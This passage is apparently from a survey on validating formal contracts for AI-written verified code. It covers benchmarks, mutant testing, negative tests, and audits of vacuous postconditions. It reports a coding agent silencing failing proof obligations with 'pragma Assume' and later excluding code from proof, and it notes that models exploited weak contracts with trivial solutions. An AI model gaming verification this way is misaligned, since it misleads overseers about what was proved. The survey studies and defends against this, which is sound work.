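| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Almost a fifth of GPT-5.3 Codex's contracts accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't. Asking a model to read the contracts was a poor substitute for testing them. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own contracts, it approved 49 of 191 that compiled but failed a test.

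Writing the contract was often harder than writing the program. In Python, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong contract.

*VERINA*, with 189 tasks in Lean, also has a reference contract for each task. If P and Q are the reference precondition and postcondition, and Q′ is the model's postcondition, the evaluator checks on each test (x, y) whether

P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y)

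A failure means the model's postcondition accepts an output that the reference rejects. Swapping Q and Q′ checks whether the postcondition rejects an output that the reference accepts. The reference can be wrong, however. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found errors in 10% of the expert-written contracts in an older Dafny benchmark, and its own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

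Tests from any source can miss a requirement. For example, if no test contains a tie, a contract can fail to enforce the tie-breaking rule and still score 100%. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, try to prevent this by having a model split the task description into separate requirements and write tests for each. In their example, which asks for the most frequent element of a list, a test on [1, 2] showed that the first draft didn't enforce the tie-breaking rule. The model then repaired only the clause linked to that requirement. Once a contract passes, the model writes further tests intended to break it. The method helps when the model identified a requirement but formalized it badly. If the model left out a requirement when splitting up the description, it probably won't write a test for it either.

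### Clauses that no program can evaluate

A program can check a clause about every position in a sequence because there are finitely many positions. But the clause `exists k :: k * k == n` ranges over all the integers, so when n = 7 a search never finds a suitable k and never ends. Such a search can confirm a true "exists" by finding an example, and refute a false "for all" by finding a counterexample, but showing that an "exists" is false or a "for all" is true needs a proof.

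Sometimes the author can add a bound. For example, if n is nonnegative, trying k from 0 to n is enough. For other clauses, a bound doesn't help much. A contract for finding the fewest coins that add up to n may require that no shorter list of coins has the same sum, and the number of shorter lists to check grows exponentially with their length.

Harder problems need such clauses more often. In VeriContest, Post2Exe failed to translate 5% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems, 12% for medium ones and 18% for hard ones. It failed on 41% of those for the harder Codeforces problems. Contracts for harder problems, which most need testing, are therefore the least likely to be tested.

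Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* when they restated 1,007 of the benchmark's contracts in a different notation. The test suites could validate 658 of the new versions. For 134 others, the check couldn't enumerate a quantifier's values, and for 169 the tests didn't finish. A review found no mistakes, but it covered only a sample of 20 of the 134 contracts with quantifiers.

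In *Verus-SpecGym*, Verus first tries to prove that the contract accepts the test, then that the contract rejects it. If both attempts fail, the evaluator compiles the contract and runs it. *Verus-SpecGym* extends Verus's compiler for specifications to handle sets, maps and bounded quantifiers over several variables. It drops the proof that the compiled code matches the original clause, because that proof could fail for reasons unrelated to the test. In *VERINA*, Lean tries to decide the formula and, if it can't, tests it on generated values. *VERINA* accounts for cases that remain unknown by giving an upper and a lower bound on the final score.

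*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* uses proofs instead of execution. A language model has to prove in Rocq that the contract accepts each positive test. The best generator, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote contracts that passed all their tests for 28.0% of 164 problems. But with the same model as prover, the human-written reference contracts passed for only 30.5%, so the low scores mostly reflect how hard the proofs are.

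The study's negative tests eliminated none of the contracts that had passed the positive ones, for any of the six models, probably because the negative tests were too lenient. There were ten per problem, all from altered versions of the reference program. A contract failed only if a model judged that it accepted the wrong output and then proved it, so a contract that did accept the wrong output still passed if the model misjudged it or couldn't complete the proof. The study attributes the result partly to the large number of positive tests, about 756 per problem, but that can't explain it, because `ensures true` passes any number of positive tests.

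### Altered programs

Another way to test a contract is to alter the program and run the verifier again with the contract unchanged. The altered program is called a *mutant*. If a mutant behaves differently from the original program but still verifies, it is an example of a wrong program that the contract accepts. The tool MutDafny applies this method to Dafny programs. The method needs no test suite or collection of wrong outputs.

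*SWE-Proof* (2026) screened its contracts with mutants, which are copies of the reference program with a single change each. The verifier rejected about 99% of the 25,457 mutants, and 1,996 of the 2,133 eligible specification bundles rejected all of theirs. A bundle had to reject at least 80% of its mutants to enter the benchmark. *SWE-Proof* describes this threshold as a limit on how loose a specification can be, not a measure of its correctness.

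A specification can score highly and still have a serious defect, because mutants resemble the program they come from. Four natural mistakes in code for the maximum of s are reversing the comparison, which returns the minimum; never updating r, which returns the first element; always updating r, which returns the last element; and stopping one element early, which returns the maximum of everything before the last element. Each of these values occurs in s, so any wrong result is too small. The clause "r is at least every element" therefore rejects all four mutants and scores 100%, even though, with 32-bit integers, a program that always returns the largest possible integer satisfies it. The other clause, "r occurs in s", accepts all four and scores zero.

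The verifier can also reject a mutant for a reason unrelated to the postcondition. Reversing the comparison breaks the loop invariant that `r` is at least every element seen so far, so Dafny would reject that mutant even if the postcondition were `true`. *Spec-Harness* reports a case with 33 mutants of `changeCase`. The empty contract `ensures true` scored 0.09 because the Java verifier couldn't prove a range check in the altered code. The model's weak contract scored 0.36. An exact contract scored 0.94 because two of the mutants behaved the same as the original, so no contract could distinguish them.

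Someone has to inspect the surviving mutants to find out which are harmless. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* describes this as a significant manual effort with many false alarms.

Running mutants on tests avoids the proof failures, but according to *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), eliminating a mutant shows only that the contract rejects at least one of its wrong outputs. For example, suppose a program should return a list's maximum, and a mutant always returns 1. A contract requiring the result to be at least every element rejects the mutant's output for [0, 2], which eliminates the mutant, but accepts its wrong output for [0, 0].

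### Proof in both directions

Zeng and colleagues use neither tests nor a reference contract. They require two proofs about a program C and its contract:

P(x) ⇒ Q(x, C(x))

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ y = C(x)

The first is ordinary verification. The second means that any output the contract accepts must be the one the program returns. For the weak contract "at least every element", the second check would look like this in Dafny:

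```
method CheckMax(s: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0
{
  var r: int := *;
  assume forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] <= r;
  var value := Max(s);
  assert r == value;
}
```

The check takes an arbitrary `r` that meets the postcondition and asserts that `r` equals the result of `Max`. The assertion fails because `r` could be larger than that result. It holds under the full contract, which allows only one answer.

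Dafny can use only what the contract guarantees about `Max`, so passing the check proves that the contract permits only one output per input. Silva and colleagues define a strong contract this way. Unlike a test suite, a successful proof covers every allowed input.

A bad contract can still pass both proofs. Examples include the one for one-element sequences, any contract with a contradictory precondition, and a contract that exactly describes a faulty program's behavior.

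Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step in which a model translates the contract back into English for the user to confirm. This step follows the consistency checks that Sun and colleagues introduced in *Clover* (2024). When Zeng and colleagues built their benchmark, they had one model describe the contract in words and another compare the description with the original task. They also had a model translate the contract alone into Python, and the resulting program had to pass the task's unit tests. If the contract omits a requirement, the program may fail those tests and reveal the omission. But a model given a function called `Max` and the clause "at least every element" will probably write a correct maximum anyway, because it can infer the intended behavior.

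Requiring a unique output also rules out intended freedom, so the shortest-path contract fails the second proof. An author who needs a passing result could add an arbitrary tie-breaking rule or, worse, copy the program into the contract:

```
ensures r == MaxByLoop(s)
```

If `MaxByLoop` is a recursive version of the same algorithm, both proofs may be easy, but the contract is no more independent a check than the one that used `CountDivisibleInRange`. Zeng and colleagues discourage this by forbidding recursive definitions in the contracts they generate. *VERINA* has models write the code and the contract independently, because a model that sees one while writing the other could make the two match by definition. It doesn't yet check whether the independently written code and contract match.

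The methods differ most in what someone has to supply before they can run:

| Method | Tests | Trusted program | Reference contract | Requirement on the clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post2Exe | Yes | Yes, to make the tests | For preconditions | Executable |
| Contest hacks | Yes, with a checker | No | No | Provable or executable on each test |
| Comparison with a reference | Yes | No | Yes | Decidable or testable on each test |
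| Mutants and a verifier | No | Yes | No | Provable for the original program |
| Proof in both directions | No | No | No | Provable for all inputs |

When an AI-written program comes with its own contract, there is usually no trusted program or reference contract to compare that contract against, so tests are the most realistic option. Altering the outputs of even a dozen hand-labeled examples can produce negative tests, as long as someone confirms that the altered outputs are wrong.

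### How well models write contracts

The best results on the four test-based benchmarks are far apart:

- On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct contract for 57.2% of the problems, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 27.2%. Each model had one attempt without tools.
- On *Verus-SpecGym*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.8% as an agent with access to Verus.
- On *VERINA*, Ye and colleagues reached 86.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 and their method of repairing contracts requirement by requirement. The best model in the original 2025 study, o4-mini, managed 51.0% with one attempt.
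- In the Rocq study, the best score was the 28.0% that mostly reflected proof difficulty.

A benchmark's setup seems to affect scores as much as the choice of model does. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest on *Verus-SpecGym*, scored only 22.6% on VeriContest. The two benchmarks differ in their problems and in how much chance they give a model to fix its mistakes. Syntax errors made up 72% of GPT-5.5's failures on VeriContest and 49% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and an agent that can run the verifier would catch most of these. Among contracts that parsed, about 83% of GPT-5.5's and about 42% of Claude Opus 4.7's were correct.

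These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their successors are probably better at this. On VeriContest's proof-writing task, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13.8% of problems at its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,007 problems in Lean, with repeated checks allowed. But better provers don't necessarily write better contracts. When Xie and colleagues asked for contract, code and proof together on the sorted-array problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search but proved only `result.len() == 2`. The code passed every functional test and Verus accepted the proof, so only a test of the contract could reveal that it guaranteed nothing about the result except its length.

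### Searching for constant and identity programs

A contract with a rejection score of 99% may still have a constant solution, and a score of 50% doesn't mean that it has one.

Some existing methods partly search for constant solutions. Silva and colleagues' tool tries a body that returns default values. VeriContest's automatic edits include replacing a return value, and its altered outputs include zero and the empty string. Other design choices make these solutions harder to find. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) train models to write assertions inside programs and use mutants to judge how strong the assertions are. They discard any mutant that fails every test as too broken to be informative. VeriContest applies the same filter to the broken programs that its language model writes. If every test for the maximum has a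 positive answer, the program that returns 0 fails them all and is discarded, even though Tan's model learned to write this kind of program.

Where the postcondition can run as code, searching directly for trivial programs that satisfy it would take little compute. A tester could evaluate the postcondition on ten candidate outputs, such as 0, 1, −1, the largest integer, the empty list and the input itself, for every test input. With VeriContest's average of 246 inputs, that makes 2,460 evaluations per problem, about as many as its negative tests already need. A single rejection eliminates a candidate. If a candidate survives, the verifier can try to prove that the one-line program returning it meets the specification. A successful proof would show that the specification accepts that output for every input.

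The list should include returning the input unchanged, because this satisfies some contracts that no constant does, such as a sorting contract that requires the same elements but doesn't require them to be in order. The search would still miss `return s[0]` and any constant not on the list. When it does find a trivial output that satisfies the contract, a person would have to decide whether the contract is defective or was meant to allow that output.

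## What audits of accepted AI-written code have found

Every test in the previous section requires a postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues audited one code-generation pipeline and found that about nine in ten of the programs Dafny accepted had no postcondition.

### Programs that guarantee nothing about their output

The pipeline comes from Li and colleagues (2025), who had a model write each solution in Dafny and then compiled it to Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Opus 4.7 and drew ten samples for each problem in three sets of Python exercises. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs.

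| Benchmark | Samples | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Postcondition names a specification function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

For 1,539 of the 1,625 accepted HumanEval programs, then, Dafny proved little more than that the code terminates and stays within bounds.

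The model wasn't cheating, because nobody had asked it for postconditions. The prompt's worked example has a method without a postcondition and a `Main` method full of `expect` statements. For the maximum, that form would look like this:

```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)

method Main() {
  var r := Max([3, 7]);
  expect r == 7;
}
```

Dafny assumes during verification that an `expect` statement succeeds, and the compiled program tests it at run time. The body `r := 0` would therefore verify, and the mistake would show up only when someone ran `Main`. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric, not the pipeline, which did what its designers intended. The problem is reporting 99.1% as the share of programs proved correct.

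Of the 1,625 programs that Dafny accepted for HumanEval problems, 1,519 passed the benchmark's own tests. On HumanEval+, which has stricter tests for the same problems, 1,270 passed, so more than a fifth failed at least one test.

Programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without on all three benchmarks (80.2% against 94.2% on HumanEval). Only 86 HumanEval programs had a postcondition, and the model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems, so the gap does not show that writing a contract harms the code.

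### Checking that the contract uses the specification

Vempaty and colleagues propose a quick check for pipelines that keep the specification in a separate file, which they call the *ensures-binding gate*. A method with postcondition clauses E₁, …, Eₙ passes if

n ≥ 1, and some Eᵢ names a predicate or function that the specification file declares

The check reads the program's syntax tree, needs no solver and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. It catches the Dafny file that defines a strong predicate for the maximum but never uses it. When the team first ran the check on components from their own pipeline that Dafny had accepted, about 27% failed. They note that this is an estimate and that confirming it would require the original records.

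A contract that fails the gate isn't necessarily vacuous. The full contract for `Max` fails, because its two clauses state the condition directly instead of naming a predicate. This one passes:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(s: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(s, r)
```

Even if `MaxCorrect` is correct, the clause `MaxCorrect(s, r) || true` would pass, because the gate only checks for the name. So the 1.9% in the table doesn't measure the share of meaningful contracts. The 3.4% of accepted HumanEval programs that had a postcondition but failed the gate may include some good ones. The 94.7% with no postcondition is more informative, because it doesn't depend on where a pipeline keeps its definitions.

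### AxDafny's checks

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe an agent that receives a fixed Dafny contract and has up to 20 attempts to write the code and proof. It accepts a program only after four checks:

1. Every original `requires` and `ensures` clause must still be present.
2. A text filter rejects `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` and `{:extern}`, which marks code that Dafny trusts without seeing it.
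3. Dafny must verify the file.
4. A language model looks for other tricks, such as rewriting a predicate so that it is always true.

The clause check permits additions so that helper methods can have their own contracts. As described, it would also let a model add `requires |s| == 1` to `Max`, since all the original clauses would remain. The model in step 4 might catch this, and the rules of the accompanying benchmark forbid changes to the given specification. The exact comparison that Ma and colleagues used would stop it, but it also penalizes a model that strengthens a weak contract. Allowing new postconditions but no new preconditions on the given method would avoid both problems.

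Breen and colleagues also checked the contracts before any model attempted them. Their benchmark has 250 programming-contest problems with Dafny contracts that a model drafted and people reviewed. None lacked a postcondition or had a trivially true one. A language model compared each contract with the problem statement and flagged 14, all of which the team fixed. One of them had represented a set of chosen objects as a sequence without forbidding duplicates.

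They then tried to verify placeholder programs, and programs altered to return a constant or an empty value. None verified, although the tool could make the altered versions for only 234 of the problems. This check resembles the search for constant solutions proposed in the previous section. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of the problems in a single attempt and 56.4% as part of AxDafny, so programs like `result := 0` are unlikely to account for much of either figure. The check doesn't rule out trivial programs that use their input.

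### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, uses separate agents to plan the program and to write its contracts, code and proofs. According to Emergence AI's *VCG*, each verified component comes with its own Dafny certificate. The ensures-binding gate runs inside the repair loop, so all 18,008 components that VCG shipped as verified pass it. In two experiments that produced Rust code, the researchers counted a program as fully verified only if every component had a certificate. They then ran these programs on tests the agents hadn't seen.

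| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Some of these 353 failures probably come from weak contracts, but a program can also fail because its components don't fit together, because the translation from Dafny to Rust introduced an error, because the expected answer in the test is wrong, or because it runs out of time or memory. The researchers list such causes but don't say how common each one was.

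Breen and colleagues compiled AxDafny's 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original contest tests. Only 38 passed. Of the other 89, 83 exceeded the time limit and six exceeded the memory limit. None failed because of a wrong answer, though a program that timed out might have given one if it had kept running. The contracts don't cover speed, so the agent could choose slow algorithms that were easy to prove correct, and Dafny's sets and maps are slow in Python. Time limits are probably less of a problem for VCG's Rust programs, but the AxDafny results show that a failed test alone doesn't show that the contract is at fault.

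Passing the tests doesn't show that the contract is sound either. Vempaty and colleagues ran VeriContest's complete evaluation, which includes running the postcondition on correct and wrong outputs, on the 1,316 programs from that benchmark that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed. The paper doesn't break down the other 781 by cause. Since their code and proofs had already passed once, most of the failures presumably concern the contracts, perhaps including some that the tool couldn't translate. If so, defective contracts are far more common in VCG's output than the 14.82% suggests, and the hidden tests missed them because the model's code was correct anyway.

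### Silenced proofs and missing requirements

Philipp's SPARK collection is closer to software that someone might deploy. Of its 49,280 proof obligations, 5,039 belong to the human-written hash map, which leaves 44,241 for code that agents wrote. The total is a poor guide to what was proved. GNATprove proved that the hash functions, the AES cipher and the key-exchange function X25519 match a mathematical model. For the post-quantum schemes and network protocols, it proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access, apart from one limited property of a signature scheme.

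The agent used `pragma Assume` to silence failing proof obligations, which Philipp calls specification gaming. No requirement was missing, and the prover had correctly reported the obligations as open. Human review caught the pragma, but a text search would have found it too.

The agent's later habit of excluding code from proof is harder to control. Philipp sees it as the same behavior in a new form. Because some exclusions are legitimate, he rejected a blanket ban and relied on written instructions and review. An automatic check could at least list every exclusion and require a person to approve each one.

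The defects in FrodoKEM and SSH are missing requirements. There is no sign that the agent gained anything from them, since a wrong encoding or field order made no obligation easier to prove. For SSH, the standard derives each session key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

where K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the key exchange, X is a letter identifying the key, and ‖ joins the fields together. The agent wrote K ‖ X ‖ H instead. The opening handshake depends on H but not on the derived keys, so only encrypted traffic with OpenSSH could expose the mistake.

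If the same agent had written both ends of the connection, both would probably have used the same wrong order and communicated without errors. Philipp warns that tests carry the same risk, because an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into each. He didn't separately audit the agents' tests.

The FrodoKEM encoder was correct only for the smallest parameter set, so it passed the official test vectors for that set and failed only on those for the larger sets. Although the tests came from an independent source, running them only for the smallest set would have missed the error.

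### Weak contracts in the vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues inspected accepted programs by hand, picking five at random for each combination of language and data source. They judged the specifications too weak in about 9% of the programs and poorly translated from the original in another 15%. In Verus, weak specifications often came from the translation, and in Lean some came from the original sources. In Dafny, they found no cheating, and the models had "correctly" given trivial solutions where the contract allowed them. Such solutions count toward the 82% success rate.

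These percentages are rough. The sample can't have included more than 125 programs, so 9% is at most about eleven programs. A source with 58 tasks also had the same weight as one with 677. Inspecting only accepted programs skews the result too, because weak contracts are easier to satisfy and so appear more often among them, while contracts that no program can meet never appear.

One group of Lean tasks suggests how much weak specifications can raise a score. Bursuc and colleagues reported results separately for 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS because the specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of these tasks and 17.9% of the other Lean tasks, though the two groups may also differ in difficulty. FVAPPS includes unit tests that could have identified the wrong programs, but the researchers didn't use them in these experiments.

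The benchmark's 161 Lean tasks from CLEVER also inherit that dataset's errors, which Sosso and colleagues had counted. Some of CLEVER's contracts may be contradictory too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude Code succeeded on 98.1% of CLEVER, but only "over entries with self-consistent premises".

Bursuc and colleagues deliberately kept defective specifications in the released collection because repairing them is part of verification. They ran their experiments on the 10,868 tasks, out of 12,504, that passed compilation and quality checks. They note that a task with a weak specification is still a valid task, though not the one its author intended. That is reasonable for measuring how well models prove things, but the acceptance rate overstates how often models write correct programs.

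### No crashes in 123 libraries

In the largest project, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem based the specifications on fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes, rather than having a model choose them. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq proofs.

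The theorems cover 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The guarantee holds within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It doesn't cover library functions the fuzz test never calls, and it doesn't show that the library returns correct results, except where the test contains an assertion about them.

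The conversion guards against empty claims because Claude couldn't make a theorem easier to prove by weakening it. Theorem used the same principle in an earlier project, *lf-lean*, where a tool takes each piece of Rocq code and derives the property that its Lean translation must satisfy. The precondition is also satisfiable, since files under 64 MB exist.

The best evidence that the theorems were not vacuous is that they sometimes couldn't be proved. OpenNET reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. A specification that every program satisfies would not have exposed them. Some of the 239 theorems could still be weak. For example, a fuzz test that discards most of its input before calling the library would be easy to prove safe, but the proof would cover little of the library's behavior.

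A program that does nothing satisfies a no-crash property, just as it satisfies the bank-transfer contract. This matters when a model repairs a library, because a patch that rejected every input would remove the crash and make the proof succeed. The project's ordinary tests therefore have to pass again after each repair.

Working on compiled code also closes the gap between the source code and the program that runs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, the proofs cover SPARK source code, but an unverified compiler produces the running program. In kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, 105 million fuzzing runs on a verified Lean implementation of zlib compression found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, which the proof assumed was correct. One of that project's main theorems says that decompressing compressed data returns the original,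 which would also be true if both functions returned their input unchanged.

The gap between what is proved and what the code does is wider when a model writes its own description of the code and proves properties of that description. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude produced essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

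### An acceptance sequence for the maximum

Suppose a model returns a verified `Max`. The checks below come from this and earlier sections, starting with those that need only a text comparison.

| Step | For `Max` | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification unchanged | Compare the contract, and any predicate it names, with the original | A deleted `r in s`; an added precondition | A contract that was weak from the start |
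| 2. No assumed obligations | Search for `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}` and `decreases *` | A body that begins with `assume false` | Any bypass that isn't on the list |
| 3. Precondition satisfiable | Evaluate it on [7], [3, 7] and the other test inputs | A negative length; a limit of one element | Valid inputs that nobody tried |
| 4. Postcondition not implied | Replace the body with `r := *` and verify each clause | A missing postcondition; `r == r` | `r >= 0` |
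| 5. Negative tests rejected | Try 3, 0 and 8 as answers for [3, 7], and a few constants on every input | A contract with only one of the two clauses | Wrong answers that nobody tried |
| 6. Hidden tests passed | Run the compiled program, including on long sequences | Slow code; faults in the compiler or runtime | Inputs without a test; a weak contract with correct code |
| 7. Human reading | Compare the contract with the request | A precise contract for the wrong task | Omissions that reviewers fill in without noticing |

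Steps 3 to 5 examine only the contract, so they can run once, before the model writes any code. Using real inputs in step 3 also exposes contradictions between an assumption and a variable's type. Tolmach and Klaus cite a mathematical example in which a model declared x to be a natural number and then assumed 3ˣ = 5. No natural number satisfies that equation, as anyone who tried to supply an x would have found.

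Claude's HumanEval programs without postconditions would fail step 4, and so would the SSH key derivation. But step 4 would also flag every other function for which someone set out to prove only that it doesn't crash. For such code, the reviewer can record that choice and skip to step 6, which is then the only check for wrong results. Tan's Cowbell Packing contract passes step 4 and fails step 5.

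If the full contract for `Max` has passed the first five steps, the proof rules out a wrong maximum in the source program, so a failure in step 6 points to something outside the proof. For example, a recursive version could verify and still run out of stack space on a million elements. The tests should come from someone other than the model that wrote the code and should stay out of its prompt. Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from their models because it is easy to write a program that passes known tests.

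Only step 7 can catch a misunderstood request. Suppose the user wanted the element furthest from zero, so [−9, 4] should give −9. The contract for `Max` requires 4, the program returns 4, and if the tests come from the same misreading, every earlier step passes. But reviewers don't reliably spot omissions, as the reviewed Bosch requirements and VeriContest contracts showed. They will probably do better with a list of accepted and rejected answers next to the formula.

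When an agent writes both the contract and the code, a person has to read and approve the contract before step 1, because otherwise there is no original to compare the submission with.
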